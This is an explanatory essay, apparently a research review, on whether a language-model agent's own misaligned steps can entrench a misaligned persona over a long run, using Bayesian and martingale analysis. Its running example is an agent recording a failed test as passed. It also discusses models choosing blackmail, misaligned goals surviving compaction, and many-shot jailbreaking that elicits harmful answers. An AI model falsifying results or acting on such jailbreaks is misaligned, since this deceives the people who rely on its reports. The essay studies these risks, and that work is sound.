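# Self-conditioning in language-model agents: can a misaligned persona entrench itself over a long run?

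## What the claim says and how it could be tested

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps by choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. Before each step, the model also reads what it wrote in earlier steps, and the effect of that earlier output on what it writes next is called self-conditioning. This is mostly useful, since an agent that could not see its own work would have to start over at every step. The worry is that an agent might take one misaligned step, meaning a step that the people who run it did not ask for and would not endorse, then read that step back and take another, until it has developed a lasting misaligned persona.

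People arguing about AI takeover often assume a system with stable goals. According to a review by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the first reason Anthropic gives for expecting little sabotage from its Claude models is that they are unlikely to have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals". But if misbehaviour makes further misbehaviour more likely, a model might keep misbehaving without such goals. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from the AI-safety group Redwood Research, argues that misalignment that arises and spreads during deployment, in this way or others, is the most plausible near-term route to AI that consistently works against its operators, though still an unlikely one for current systems.

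### How an agent run works

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model sends it a text containing standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with some reasoning and a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. The program runs the command, appends the reasoning, the call and the output to the text, and sends the whole text back with the earlier part unchanged. This repeats, possibly for hundreds of calls, until the model writes a message to the user instead of making another call. The model therefore gets information about its earlier steps only from this text, or from files that those steps changed and that it looks at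 again.

Suppose an agent has to make a piece of software faster without breaking it, and the job takes 400 steps. At step 40 a test fails, and the agent records it as a pass. The trajectory is the full sequence of the agent's reasoning, actions and tool results. The context is the text the model reads when it produces its next output. At step 41, the context contains the user's request, 39 honest steps and the falsified record. It may also contain the chain of thought from step 40, which is the reasoning the model wrote before it acted. Codex passes old reasoning back to the model in encrypted form, while some other systems drop it.

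When a run nears the maximum length of its context, the program uses compaction, which replaces the long context with a summary so that the run can continue. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide to Anthropic's tools, explains that the summary replaces everything, including user messages, model outputs, tool calls, tool results and earlier summaries. In the example, the summary might keep the line "tests pass" but leave out how that result came about. The guide also describes a lighter method, tool-result clearing, which deletes old tool results but keeps the model's own reasoning and calls. The model's own words then make up a larger share of what it reads.

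### The claim in four parts

The idea that the lapse at step 40 could grow into a lasting misaligned persona contains four separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Influence: the falsified test raises the chance of a later misaligned step.
2. Strength: the effect is large enough to persist or grow over the remaining 360 steps.
3. Spread: the effect reaches acts unlike the original one, as it would if the model had taken on a dishonest persona.
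4. Survival: the effect outlasts new inputs, such as a message from the user, and compaction.

A history of harmful actions does not always lead a model to choose another. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gave 17 models short scenarios with three harmful actions already in the history, such as paying for a leaked exam paper, and asked for the next action. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 chose a harmful action in none of 100 scenarios, though Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in 76. Adding one sentence that told the model to stay consistent with the prior history raised the rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to 91 and 96 per cent. With the same sentence after an all-safe history, no model's rate exceeded 8 per cent. The effect of a harmful history is therefore separate from the effect of an instruction to follow it, and self-conditioning matters in ordinary runs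 only if the history has an effect without the instruction.

The strength of the influence depends on whether it reinforces itself. In a self-conditioning loop, one falsified test makes a second more likely, and the second, once in the context, makes a third more likely. Loop gain is the average number of further misaligned steps that one misaligned step directly causes. At a gain of 0.5, two misaligned steps directly cause one more on average. Amplification is a rise in the average rate of misaligned steps over a run, caused by earlier misaligned steps. Entrenchment means that a stance becomes harder to reverse once it has appeared. For example, a reminder from the user might bring the agent back to honesty at step 45 but fail to at step 300. Entrenchment can occur without amplification, because some runs may settle into honesty and others into dishonesty, leaving the average rate of misaligned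 steps unchanged.

Spread to other kinds of misbehaviour would suggest a change of persona rather than a habit. A persona is a recognisable character, with its traits and aims, that a model's outputs express across different tasks. Developers train their models to express a helpful, harmless one by default, the Assistant persona. Persona drift, a term used in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), is movement away from the Assistant persona during a conversation or run. If step 40 moved the agent toward a dishonest persona, we would expect it to lie about other matters too, such as a file it deleted by mistake at step 150. If it only falsified more tests, that would look like a habit. A known related effect is emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad examples lead to broad misbehaviour. In the in-context version, the examples are in the prompt and the model's weights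 don't change.

In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) isolate spread, meaning the effect of past conduct on an unrelated decision. The model plays a person called Alex, who has received €30 by accident and must choose whether to return all, half or none of it. The decision stays the same while the account of Alex's past conduct varies between good, neutral and bad. Past conduct shifted the models' choices, and how much depended on its moral tone and intensity. But the models were given Alex's past as a story, and they may treat a story about a character differently from a record of their own actions.

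On survival, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that written text can carry an aim across a complete change of context. They gave one agent misaligned instructions and a persistent memory to write in. A later agent, with ordinary instructions and an unrelated task, then read the notes. The later agent acted on the bad goal in 58 per cent of runs when the first agent's instructions stated it outright, and in 18 per cent when they described only the first agent's values. Some goals lasted through 100 sessions of other work. Because Das and colleagues planted the misalignment themselves, their result shows that notes can pass on a misaligned aim, but leaves open whether a lapse like the one at step 40 would ever produce such an aim.

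### Other reasons a run can get worse

If the agent falsifies one result in its first hundred steps and nine in its last hundred, self-conditioning would explain the increase, but so would several more ordinary causes.

An agent may take misaligned actions throughout a run because of a constant cause, such as a task with no honest solution. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noted a willingness to take misaligned actions in order to finish difficult tasks. A constant cause can produce a pattern that looks very much like a loop. Suppose half of all runs have an impossible task, and the agent falsifies something at 10 per cent of steps in those runs and at 0.1 per cent in the others. The overall rate is about 5 per cent, but the rate immediately after a falsification is 9.9 per cent, because nearly every falsification comes from a run with an impossible task. Misaligned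 steps cluster together even though no step has influenced any other, so transcripts alone can mislead, however many one collects.

Pressure from a user could also make an agent's behavior worse over a long run. Lu and colleagues found that emotionally vulnerable users and demands that a model reflect on its own nature often drive persona drift, whereas coding and other bounded tasks keep models close to the Assistant persona. If the user grows more insistent as the deadline nears, the agent may cut more corners even if its own earlier actions have no influence on it.

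Early instructions may also fade as thousands of lines pile up after them, in which case repeating them should help. But in the multi-agent games of *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), repeating the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) made the models' behaviour degrade further. That counts against fading as a general explanation, although the models there were reading other models' messages as well as their own.

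Models also recall any given part of their context less accurately as the context grows, a decline engineers call context rot. An agent at step 350 may misreport a test simply because it has lost track of which test failed.

The dullest possibility is that independent errors add up. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out this baseline for tasks in which any error is fatal. If each step goes right with the same probability p, whatever happened before, then a run of t steps stays clean with probability p^t, and the length at which that probability has fallen to s is

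H = ln(s) / ln(p).

If the probability p of avoiding a lapse at each step is 0.999, an agent has an even chance of completing 693 steps without one, and about one in three 400-step runs contains at least one lapse. Longer runs are more likely to contain a lapse even though the rate per step stays constant. This baseline could explain a lapse somewhere in a run, but it would not easily explain one lapse in the first hundred steps followed by nine in the last hundred.

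### Changing one output and running the model again

None of the rival explanations depends on the falsified record itself, so the test is to change only that record. An experimenter replaces the falsified record at step 40 of the saved trajectory with an honest one of about the same length, leaving the task, the user's messages and the tool results unchanged. The experimenter then runs the model from that point many times with each version. The task is equally impossible in both, and the context is about equally long. If misaligned steps are more common after the falsified record, then the record caused the difference. Running a model again from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing what came before, is called resampling.

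Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran almost exactly this test in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*. Their agent is a small model on a user's device that decides, item by item, whether to carry out irreversible requests such as deleting files. One file early in the queue was under a legal hold that the legal department has lifted, so deleting it is correct. A later file is still on hold. After deleting the first file, agents were more likely to delete the second. In the most affected model, 94.5 per cent of episodes were free of violations when the early file was an ordinary one, but only 47.1 per cent were when it was the file with the lifted hold. Because that comparison changes the file as well as the agent's action, Tian and colleagues also ran a test in which they kept the file and the notice lifting its hold, and replaced only the agent's decision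 to delete with a decision to skip or to ask the user. In every model of their pooled test, the later decision moved toward the substituted one. The same swap at an ordinary file moved the skip rate only about a fifth as much.

This is good evidence that an earlier act can influence later ones, even though the earlier act here was not wrong, but it is weak evidence for anything like a persona. In some models, an exception to a different rule had less than half the effect of the similar file, or the reverse effect, which looks more like copying a precedent than a change of character.

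Sinha and colleagues used the same logic to separate self-conditioning from context rot. They had models keep a running sum over many turns and rewrote the models' past answers to contain a chosen share of errors. If accuracy drops by turn 100 with an error-free history, the drop must come from the length of the context, and any further drop when errors are added must come from the errors. They found both drops, although models that reason at length before answering did not show the second.

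Deleting the model's earlier output is a cruder test than replacing it. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, removed or summarised the assistant's side of real conversations and found that answers were often just as good. In one example, a user switches plotting methods, and the model introduces a bug by carrying over a setting from the old method. When its earlier answer is removed, it writes correct code. But deletion also shortens the context and sometimes removes information the next turn needs. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) raises this second problem for turns that refer back to an earlier answer.

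Replacing text in an agent's record can also give misleading results. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) edited the chains of thought of models that were deciding whether to blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences against blackmail had effects close to zero. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. So if a handwritten honest record at step 40 makes no difference, the reason may be that it was handwritten rather than generated by the model. Macar and colleagues also found that models often restate a removed idea a few sentences later, in which case the edited run soon resembles the original. And removing remarks about self-preservation from the blackmail reasoning barely changed the outcome, which shows that a sentence can accompany misbehaviour without driving it.

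With 100 reruns of each version, a rise in misaligned steps from 10 to 15 per cent would also be hard to distinguish from chance. The agent's effects outside the context complicate the test further. If the falsified pass is in a log file, editing only the transcript creates a contradiction the agent may notice, while editing both changes more than the model's own output.

Many safety tests are simpler than this. A continuation evaluation, for example, starts a model partway through a misbehaving trajectory and records whether it carries on. The earlier part is usually a prefill, which is text placed in the context as if the model had written it, and models can sometimes tell that they didn't write it. Such a test cannot separate the effect of the history from the effect of the situation unless it is also run with an honest history in the same situation.

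The same pair of edited and unedited runs can test the rest of the claim. To check for spread, the rerun should start at a decision unrelated to tests. To check for survival, both versions should go through compaction first. *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* mentions a security test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent's misaligned goals persisted through several compactions, and lists how many they can survive as an open question.

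## What probability theory predicts when a model reads its own output

Whether the lapse at step 40 is likely to grow depends on what the model infers when it reads that lapse back. A common starting point is to treat the model as a mixture of personas, and each line of the context as evidence about which of them is writing. Under this assumption, probability theory predicts that one lapse can decide the course of a run, but that the rate of misaligned steps, averaged over many runs, stays at its starting value. Real agents don't fully meet the conditions for this prediction.

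### A model as a mixture of personas

Language models learn by predicting the next word in a huge collection of documents. Most documents keep to one author or topic, so a good predictor has to work out from the opening what sort of document it is reading. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that this explains in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. On their account, the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share and uses it to predict what comes next. They also trained networks on a small set of artificial documents with this kind of coherence, and the networks showed in-context learning.

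Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, applied a similar idea to good and bad behaviour. They write the model's distribution over text as

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before the model has read anything. Reading text changes the weights. A racist sentence is likelier under P₋ than under P₊, so after reading one the model leans towards P₋ when it predicts the next. A recent version of this view is the persona selection model. According to the summary in *R²A* (2026), it holds that pretraining gives a model the capacity to simulate many personas, while later training and the context together shape the one it expresses.

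Anyone can write a distribution as a mixture of two components, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge. The mixture is informative only if the components behave differently enough and the model actually shifts between them. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) offers some evidence of such shifts. The experimenters gave a model lists of first-person statements by one persona and measured how closely its internal state matched each of several personas, using coefficients that sum to 1. By the end of the list, the coefficient for the correct persona averaged 0.96. Because the experimenters supplied the statements, the result concerns how models infer a persona from given text, and a model might weigh its own output differently.

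### Updating on a single lapse

Bayes' rule is easiest to use here in its odds form. If the misaligned persona has weight w, its odds are w/(1 − w). After each step,

new odds = old odds × (chance of that step under the misaligned persona ÷ chance of that step under the aligned persona).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the misaligned persona starts with a weight of 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99, and misbehaves on 30 per cent of steps, while the aligned persona misbehaves on 0.1 per cent. A bad step has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.001 = 300, so it raises the odds to 300 to 99, a weight of about 75 per cent. A clean step has a ratio of 0.7/0.999, or about 0.70. Undoing one bad step takes about 16 clean ones, because 0.70^16 is roughly 1/300.

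Now suppose the misaligned persona misbehaves on only 1 per cent of steps. One bad step multiplies its odds by 10 and raises its weight to about 9 per cent. Each clean step then multiplies the odds by 0.991, so it reverses very little of that increase.

| | Persona that misbehaves on 30% of steps | Persona that misbehaves on 1% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the lapse | 1% | 1% |
| Weight just after the lapse | 75% | 9.2% |
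| Weight after 16 further clean steps | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| Clean steps needed to undo the lapse | 16 | 254 |
| Chance of a bad step before the lapse | 0.40% | 0.11% |
| Chance of a bad step just after the lapse | 22.6% | 0.18% |

A persona that misbehaves often strongly affects the next step, but a short stretch of good conduct is enough to rule it out. A persona is hard to rule out if it misbehaves rarely, but then a single lapse barely changes what the agent does next.

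The trade-off weakens when the agent rarely has an opportunity to misbehave. If the misaligned persona falsifies 30 per cent of failed tests and otherwise acts normally, routine steps such as reading a file correctly provide no evidence of which persona is active. Only the agent's handling of failed tests does. With one failed test every 20 steps, undoing the effect of the lapse at step 40 would take about 320 of the 360 steps left in a 400-step run.

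Wolf and colleagues' measurements suggest that a likelihood ratio of 300 is not extreme. They define β as the average log likelihood ratio per sentence of text from P₋. The log odds start near −log(1/α) and rise by about β with each such sentence, so the two components become equally likely after about log(1/α)/β sentences. Since nobody can extract the true components from a model, they trained a copy of Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model to show the bad side of a trait, such as agreeableness, and used the copy as a stand-in for P₋. Their estimates of β ran from 5 to 20, which corresponds to ratios of about 150 to several hundred million per sentence. Their estimates of the starting weight, α, were also far below 1 per cent. When they fed the original model text from the disagreeable copy, its behaviour shifted after about three sentences.

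Wolf and colleagues also compared this chat model with one trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Without RLHF, β was about five times smaller. Alignment training may therefore make the ill-behaved component rarer but make each sign of it stronger evidence that it is present, although this is their conjecture.

Self-conditioning can also protect a model. Wolf and colleagues analyse a conversation in which a user tries to talk a model into misbehaving. The model's early replies most likely come from the well-behaved component, and once in the context they count as evidence for it. The amount of hostile text required by their theorem to guarantee misbehaviour therefore grows with the total length of the model's replies. An agent that has already taken 39 honest steps should benefit in the same way.

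### Why the average does not move

The examples so far have assumed that a lapse has occurred. In an ordinary run, the model produces lapses itself at the rate its predictions imply, which tightly limits how far the weights can drift.

Let w be the current weight of the misaligned persona, p the rate at which that persona misbehaves, and r the rate for the aligned persona. The model's predicted chance of a bad next step is

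q = wp + (1 − w)r.

Suppose the model samples its next step from exactly this prediction. With probability q the step is bad, and Bayes' rule gives a new weight of wp/q. With probability 1 − q it is clean, and the new weight is w(1 − p)/(1 − q). The expected new weight is therefore

q × wp/q + (1 − q) × w(1 − p)/(1 − q) = wp + w(1 − p) = w.

The same holds at every later step, so the expected weight at step 400 equals the weight at the start. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The average rate of bad steps depends only on the expected weight, so that rate doesn't change either. In the first example, the weight starts at 1 per cent and has a 0.4 per cent chance of rising to 75 per cent and a 99.6 per cent chance of falling to 0.7 per cent. These outcomes average out to 1 per cent.

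Sampling step by step from a mixture of personas produces the same distribution of trajectories as drawing one persona at random at the start and keeping it throughout. Suppose the misaligned persona starts with a weight of 1 per cent in each of 1,000 runs of 400 steps. In about 10 runs the model will act as the misaligned persona would, with about 120 bad steps per run. In the other 990 it will average 0.4 bad steps per run. The rate across all runs is 0.4 per cent at both the first step and the last, so there is no amplification on average. The persona still becomes entrenched in some runs, because by the end its weight is close to 0 or close to 1 in almost every run.

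The lapse still has a causal effect, because the model has no record of its persona other than the text. If an experimenter changed the first step of a run from clean to bad and let the model continue, we would expect about 81 bad steps over the next 360, compared with about 1 after a clean start. A test that edits one step and reruns the model can therefore find a large effect even if runs do not get worse over time on average. Lapses raise the weight sharply but are rare, and the many clean steps each lower it slightly, so the two effects balance.

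The proof covers only text that the model samples itself. User messages and tool results come from outside the model and can push the weights in one direction for as long as they keep arriving. Wolf and colleagues were able to misalign a model with three sentences because another model had written them. An agent facing one impossible test after another might shift in the same way.

### Do misaligned characters absorb a model?

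*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Nardo, 2023) makes the best-known argument that a model should end up misaligned. Nardo calls the character that developers want a "luigi" and its rebellious opposite a "waluigi", after two Nintendo characters. The post builds on simulator theory, a version of the mixture view in which a model's output is a weighted blend of simulated characters, and the prompt updates the weights in a roughly Bayesian way.

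Nardo first argues that creating a luigi makes a waluigi easier to reach. Specifying a character's traits takes a lot of information, but reversing them takes very little. Rules also tend to appear in text near people who break them. A forum that bans discussion of pink elephants, for example, has probably had trouble with people discussing them. Nardo then argues that the switch to a waluigi is hard to undo. Polite replies never rule out a waluigi, because it can pretend to be polite, but a single rude reply rules out the luigi, which is never rude. Nardo concludes that waluigis are attractor states and that a model will collapse into one if the conversation is long enough. As evidence, Nardo cites transcripts in which Microsoft's Bing Chat turned hostile and never became friendly again.

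The asymmetry follows from Bayes' rule. If the aligned persona never misbehaves, then r = 0, a single bad step has an infinite likelihood ratio, and the weight of the misaligned persona goes to 1 and stays there. This makes the misaligned persona an absorbing state, but not every run reaches it. A commenter on the post gives a counterexample in which the luigi always writes the letter A, the waluigi writes A or B with equal chance, and each starts with a weight of one half. Each A doubles the odds in favour of the luigi and makes B less likely, and the chance that a B ever appears is 50 per cent.

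The martingale result generalises this. The chance of ending up in the absorbing state equals the starting weight, so a misaligned persona that starts at 1 per cent takes over in at most 1 per cent of runs. The expected weight can't exceed 1 per cent, so the chance that the weight ever reaches 50 per cent, even temporarily, is at most 2 per cent.

The best reply is that a model's context is limited. Suppose the model in the example can read only the last 10 letters. Ten As bring the waluigi's weight down to 1/1025, but no lower, because older As drop out of the context. If a waluigi that has written one B keeps writing Bs, the luigi's weight stays at zero permanently. Collapse is then certain, but at about 1 chance in 2,050 per letter, it would take about 2,000 letters on average. Nardo accepted this correction in the comments and also conceded that the transitions "aren't inevitable", since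 a model can get stuck in other ways, such as endlessly repeating a word.

This floor is far too low to matter for an agent whose context holds hundreds of steps. Compaction is a more realistic problem. If each summary leaves out the record of clean conduct, the weight of the misaligned persona returns to 1 per cent after each compaction. If the summaries do record lapses, the weight doesn't reset in the same way once a run is misaligned. Ten compactions would then amount to ten draws at 1 per cent each, or nearly a 10 per cent chance of ending up misaligned.

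The claim that a luigi never misbehaves is also doubtful. Another commenter used one of Nardo's jailbreaks, a prompt designed to get around a model's training, to get one harmful answer from ChatGPT, but the model went back to behaving well on further requests. Nardo asked whether this might be a waluigi pretending, but if good behaviour always counts as possible pretence, it is hard to see what could disprove the theory. A third commenter suggested that training on conversations in which an assistant corrects its small deviations would remove most of the effect. In Bayesian terms, a first lapse does not rule out an aligned persona that sometimes slips and then corrects itself, and the correction is strong evidence for that persona.

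### Sharpened and miscalibrated models

The martingale proof assumes that a model samples from its own unmodified predictions. But developers often sharpen those predictions, making likely steps even more likely. One way is to lower the temperature, a sampling setting that controls randomness. Training can have a similar effect. In *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, Karwowski and Douglas (2026) studied models that predict actions from a desired goal and are then trained further on their own actions. They proved that, in the deterministic case, this retraining is equivalent to lowering the temperature.

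Sharpening makes a bad step less likely if its chance was below 50 per cent and more likely if it was above. Suppose a model squares the probabilities of a bad and a clean step and rescales them to add up to 1, which is what halving the temperature would do to a choice between the two. In the first example, the chance of a bad step just after the lapse was 22.6 per cent. Sharpening cuts it to about 8 per cent, and the expected weight of the misaligned persona now falls from 75 per cent to about 70 per cent over the next step. If the misaligned persona instead misbehaves on 90 per cent of steps, one lapse raises its weight from 1 to 90 per cent and the chance of another bad step to 81 per cent. Sharpening raises that chance to 95 per cent, and the expected weight climbs to 97 per cent. Lowering the temperature should therefore make first lapses rarer but make it harder for a run that has already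 gone badly wrong to recover.

Models may also not be good Bayesian predictors. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) showed several models the results of 50 flips of a biased coin and had them generate more, with each model reading its own earlier flips. A Bayesian predictor's average should stay the same however many flips it generates. Over 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, but over 100 they drifted out of it more often. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 model, perhaps because they had been trained to follow instructions. Falck and colleagues call such drift "introspective hallucination" because the model changes its predictions based only on its own output. These are old models and a toy task, but the tendency to drift over longer stretches is relevant to a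 run of 400 steps.

Reasoning about real questions gives more direct evidence of drift towards what a model already believes. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had six models reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate model rated how strongly the text supported a given answer as the reasoning went on. For a Bayesian reasoner, the starting belief should not predict the direction of the change. He and colleagues fitted the line

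change in belief = M × starting belief + constant,

and found a positive M in 51 of 54 set-ups that used chain-of-thought reasoning. The average was about 0.04 for forecasting and 0.10 for contested opinions. A score of 0.10 means that a starting belief 10 percentage points higher leads to an update that is 1 point higher on average, and these effects can add up over several steps. Telling the models to think critically barely reduced the overall average.

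Errors in the ratings are unlikely to explain this result, because if the rater overstates a starting belief by chance, the belief will appear to fall afterwards, which pushes M below zero. The result could instead arise because models state their first view cautiously and their conclusion firmly, with no real change in belief. The study also concerns opinions rather than conduct, so it supports the general possibility of self-reinforcement but does not show that misaligned steps reinforce themselves.

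### Treating one's own actions as evidence about the world

A model can also go wrong by treating its own choices as evidence about things it doesn't know. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion and illustrate it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns, correctly, that the prize is in whichever box the expert opens. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. It then treats that choice as if the expert had made it and becomes certain that it will find the prize, although the probability is still 50 per cent.

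Let θ be the location of the prize and a the action. The model computes P(θ | a), the probability of θ given that somebody took action a. Because the model chose a without any knowledge of θ, it should instead use P(θ | do(a)), where "do" marks the action as an intervention from outside the usual chain of causes. The choice carries no information about θ, so P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ). Taking the action should therefore leave the model's estimate of θ unchanged, though the model can still learn from the result.

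Ortega and colleagues extend the example to a row of five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The imaginary expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A model that treated its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of three sample runs of 20 rounds. In one of those two, it played the same wrong machine almost every round, although the run produced only five payouts. When such a model chooses a machine, it multiplies that machine's odds of being the best, relative to any other, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the machine then fails to pay out, the model multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so even a losing play doubles the odds. A model that treated its choices as interventions ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three of its runs.

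The same mistake could affect the agent at step 40. An engineer who marks a failing test as passed often has a reason, such as knowing that the test is broken. An agent that marks one as passed without a reason may later read its own entry as a sign that the test was broken, and ignore the next failure too. It would be acting on a false belief about the software, without any change of persona.

Self-delusion is consistent with the martingale property. Before choosing a box, the model gives each an even chance of holding the prize. After choosing, it is equally likely to be certain of either one, so its average belief is unchanged. But the next observation comes from the world rather than the model's predictions, so the property no longer guarantees that the average stays the same. Evidence that should correct the model may have too little effect, as it did with the slot machines.

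As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose leaving the model's own actions out of the update and keeping only their results. If an agent treated its lapse this way, the misaligned persona in the first example would stay at a weight of 1 per cent, and the chance of another bad step would stay at 0.4 per cent. Training a model to do this is harder, because their method needs an expert who is available during training. The method lets the model act and then penalises it for giving low probability to what the expert would have done at that point. Recorded demonstrations aren't enough, because they don't include what the expert would have done after the model's own mistake.

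Ordinary pretraining gives a model little reason to distinguish its own output from text that others wrote. As *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains, the training text already exists and doesn't depend on what the model outputs, so the model learns to predict text by others. This is less true when developers train on model-generated text. Retraining a model on its own actions, which Karwowski and Douglas analyse, reduces a related flaw in goal-conditioned models while also sharpening their output. Agents trained heavily on their own runs may therefore suffer less from self-delusion.

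Self-delusion also matters less when the agent has good outside evidence, and Ortega and colleagues expect its effect to be negligible if the observations reveal enough about the task. For example, an agent that can rerun the test and read the result has little need to infer anything from its own earlier entry.

### Loop gain

If lapses do feed on themselves, the loop gain, g, gives a simple way to estimate how far the process goes. One initial bad step directly causes g more on average, those cause g² more between them, and so on. When g is below 1, the expected total is

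1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g).

This gives a total of 2 bad steps at g = 0.5 and 10 at g = 0.9. When g is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite, although in practice the end of the run limits it. As g approaches 1, small errors in g change the total greatly. The total is 5 at g = 0.8 and 20 at g = 0.95.

Gain depends on how strongly a lapse influences later steps and how long that influence lasts. If a falsified test raises the chance of a bad step by half a percentage point on each of the next 100 steps, then g = 0.5. If it does so for 200 steps, g = 1. A longer context could therefore make a weak influence self-sustaining, and a compaction that removes the lapse could end that influence.

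A gain below 1 can still amplify lapses. If an agent lapses spontaneously on 0.1 per cent of steps and the gain is 0.5, the rate of bad steps rises over the run and levels off at 0.2 per cent. When the gain is above 1, some chains of lapses still die out by themselves. If each lapse causes an average of 1.5 further lapses, and the number follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of rare events), about 42 per cent of chains die out.

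The formula assumes that every lapse has the same effect, but in the mixture model later lapses have less. In the first example, the first bad step raises the chance of another from 0.4 to 22.6 per cent, and a second immediately afterwards raises it only to 30 per cent, its maximum. Clean steps also lower the chance, which the formula does not account for. An experimenter who planted one lapse, measured its effect and put the result into the formula could therefore predict a runaway loop in a model whose average rate of misbehaviour never rises. To estimate the gain properly, the experimenter would have to vary the number of earlier lapses and measure how much each additional one raises the chance.

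## Experiments that fill the prompt with examples of bad behaviour

Experiments that vary the number of bad examples in a model's context come close to measuring how much each additional lapse affects the model's later behaviour. The model didn't write the examples, so the results can't demonstrate a self-reinforcing loop. They do show how strongly bad behaviour in the context influences the next output, and how far that influence spreads.

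### The power law

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) gave models long invented dialogues in which an assistant behaves badly, then asked one more question. They tested leading models of the time, including Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 consistently led to harmful answers. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough for every model to adopt the trait.

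The effect followed a power law. If P is the probability of the harmful answer and n is the number of examples, then on average

−ln P = C × n^(−α) + K.

−ln P is zero when the harmful answer is certain and rises as the answer becomes less likely. C determines how unlikely the answer is after a single example, and α determines how quickly further examples make it more likely. K is a floor on −ln P and is often close to zero. Without K, the relation is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so researchers usually call C the intercept and α the slope.

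The slope matters more than the intercept for an agent with a long context. When K is zero, the number of examples needed to reach a given P is proportional to C^(1/α). If α is 0.5, training that doubles C quadruples the number of examples needed, but a long enough context can still hold them. If α were zero, extra examples would have no effect.

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary alignment training raised the intercept but did not reduce the slope. Training models to respond harmlessly to these same dialogues, with up to ten examples, had the same result. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper slopes, so they picked up the bad behaviour faster. The law also described how models learn harmless tasks from examples, such as answering trivia questions, which suggests that both kinds of learning work similarly. That makes the effect hard to remove, because an agent needs to learn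 from its context for tasks such as matching the style of existing code.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, found the same limit in controlled experiments on artificial data. They trained models to suppress a behaviour and then brought it back by putting examples of it in the context.

Later work suggests that training can change the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on dialogues in which the assistant misbehaves many times and then gives a good final reply. The slope became much flatter, and on some datasets it disappeared. After 48 examples, the original model often misbehaved but the fine-tuned one almost never did. This result may differ from that of Anil and colleagues because these training dialogues held up to 65 examples, whereas theirs stopped at ten. The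 method resembles the self-correction training that a commenter on *The Waluigi Effect* proposed. But Ackerman and Panickssery tested only one small model with a context of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments). On one dataset, they projected that bad answers would return at around 256 examples.

A curve of this kind may also overstate the influence of the examples, because adding examples makes the context longer. In *LongSafety* (2025), Llama 3.1 models responded less safely as the context grew. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would need to compare the results with those from an equally long context of harmless examples.

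### A slow start, then a sudden change

The power law describes an average log-probability, and a smooth change in it can produce a sharp change in behaviour. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example answers that all fitted one persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, then asked whether it would say a new statement. The share of answers that fitted the persona changed little over the first few examples, then rose steeply and levelled off near 100 per cent.

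Bigelow and colleagues explain the shape by Bayesian updating between the persona and the model's default behaviour. Their formula is

ln(odds of the persona) = b + γ × N^(1 − δ),

where N is the number of examples, b is the log odds before any examples, and γ is the strength of the evidence. The discount δ makes later examples count for less. For a Bayesian reasoner who treats each example as a separate and equally strong piece of evidence, δ would be zero. The persona becomes as likely as the default when N reaches

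N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1 − δ)).

The experimenters also shifted the starting odds by editing the model's internal activations. They used the formula to predict where the crossover would move, and the predicted and observed points had a correlation of 0.97.

The table below uses made-up values (b = −8, γ = 2 and δ = 0.5) to show what such a curve would mean for lapses.

| Bad examples in the context | Chance that the next output is bad | Average rise per example since the row above |
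|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | – |
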